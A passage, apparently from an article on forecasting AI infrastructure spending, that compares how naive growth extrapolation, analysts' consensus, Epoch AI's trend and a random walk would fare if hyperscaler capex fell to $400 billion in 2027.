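| 2024 | 226 | 145 | 180 |
| 2025 | 381 | 341 | 271 |

A forecast that repeated the previous year's growth was more accurate than the analysts' forecasts in 2025, when the boom continued, but less accurate in 2024, when spending turned upward after a flat year. It would do badly again in the first year of a bust.

If hyperscaler capex fell to $400 billion in 2027, Epoch AI's trend, the analysts' consensus and Fitzgerald's expectation would each be at least 2.5 times too high, since all three are at $1 trillion or more. The outcome would fall just inside the 95 percent interval of the random walk fitted to the June figures, which runs from about $0.4 trillion to $3.3 trillion. The random walk now looks worst in the one-year comparison, but it would then have the best record.
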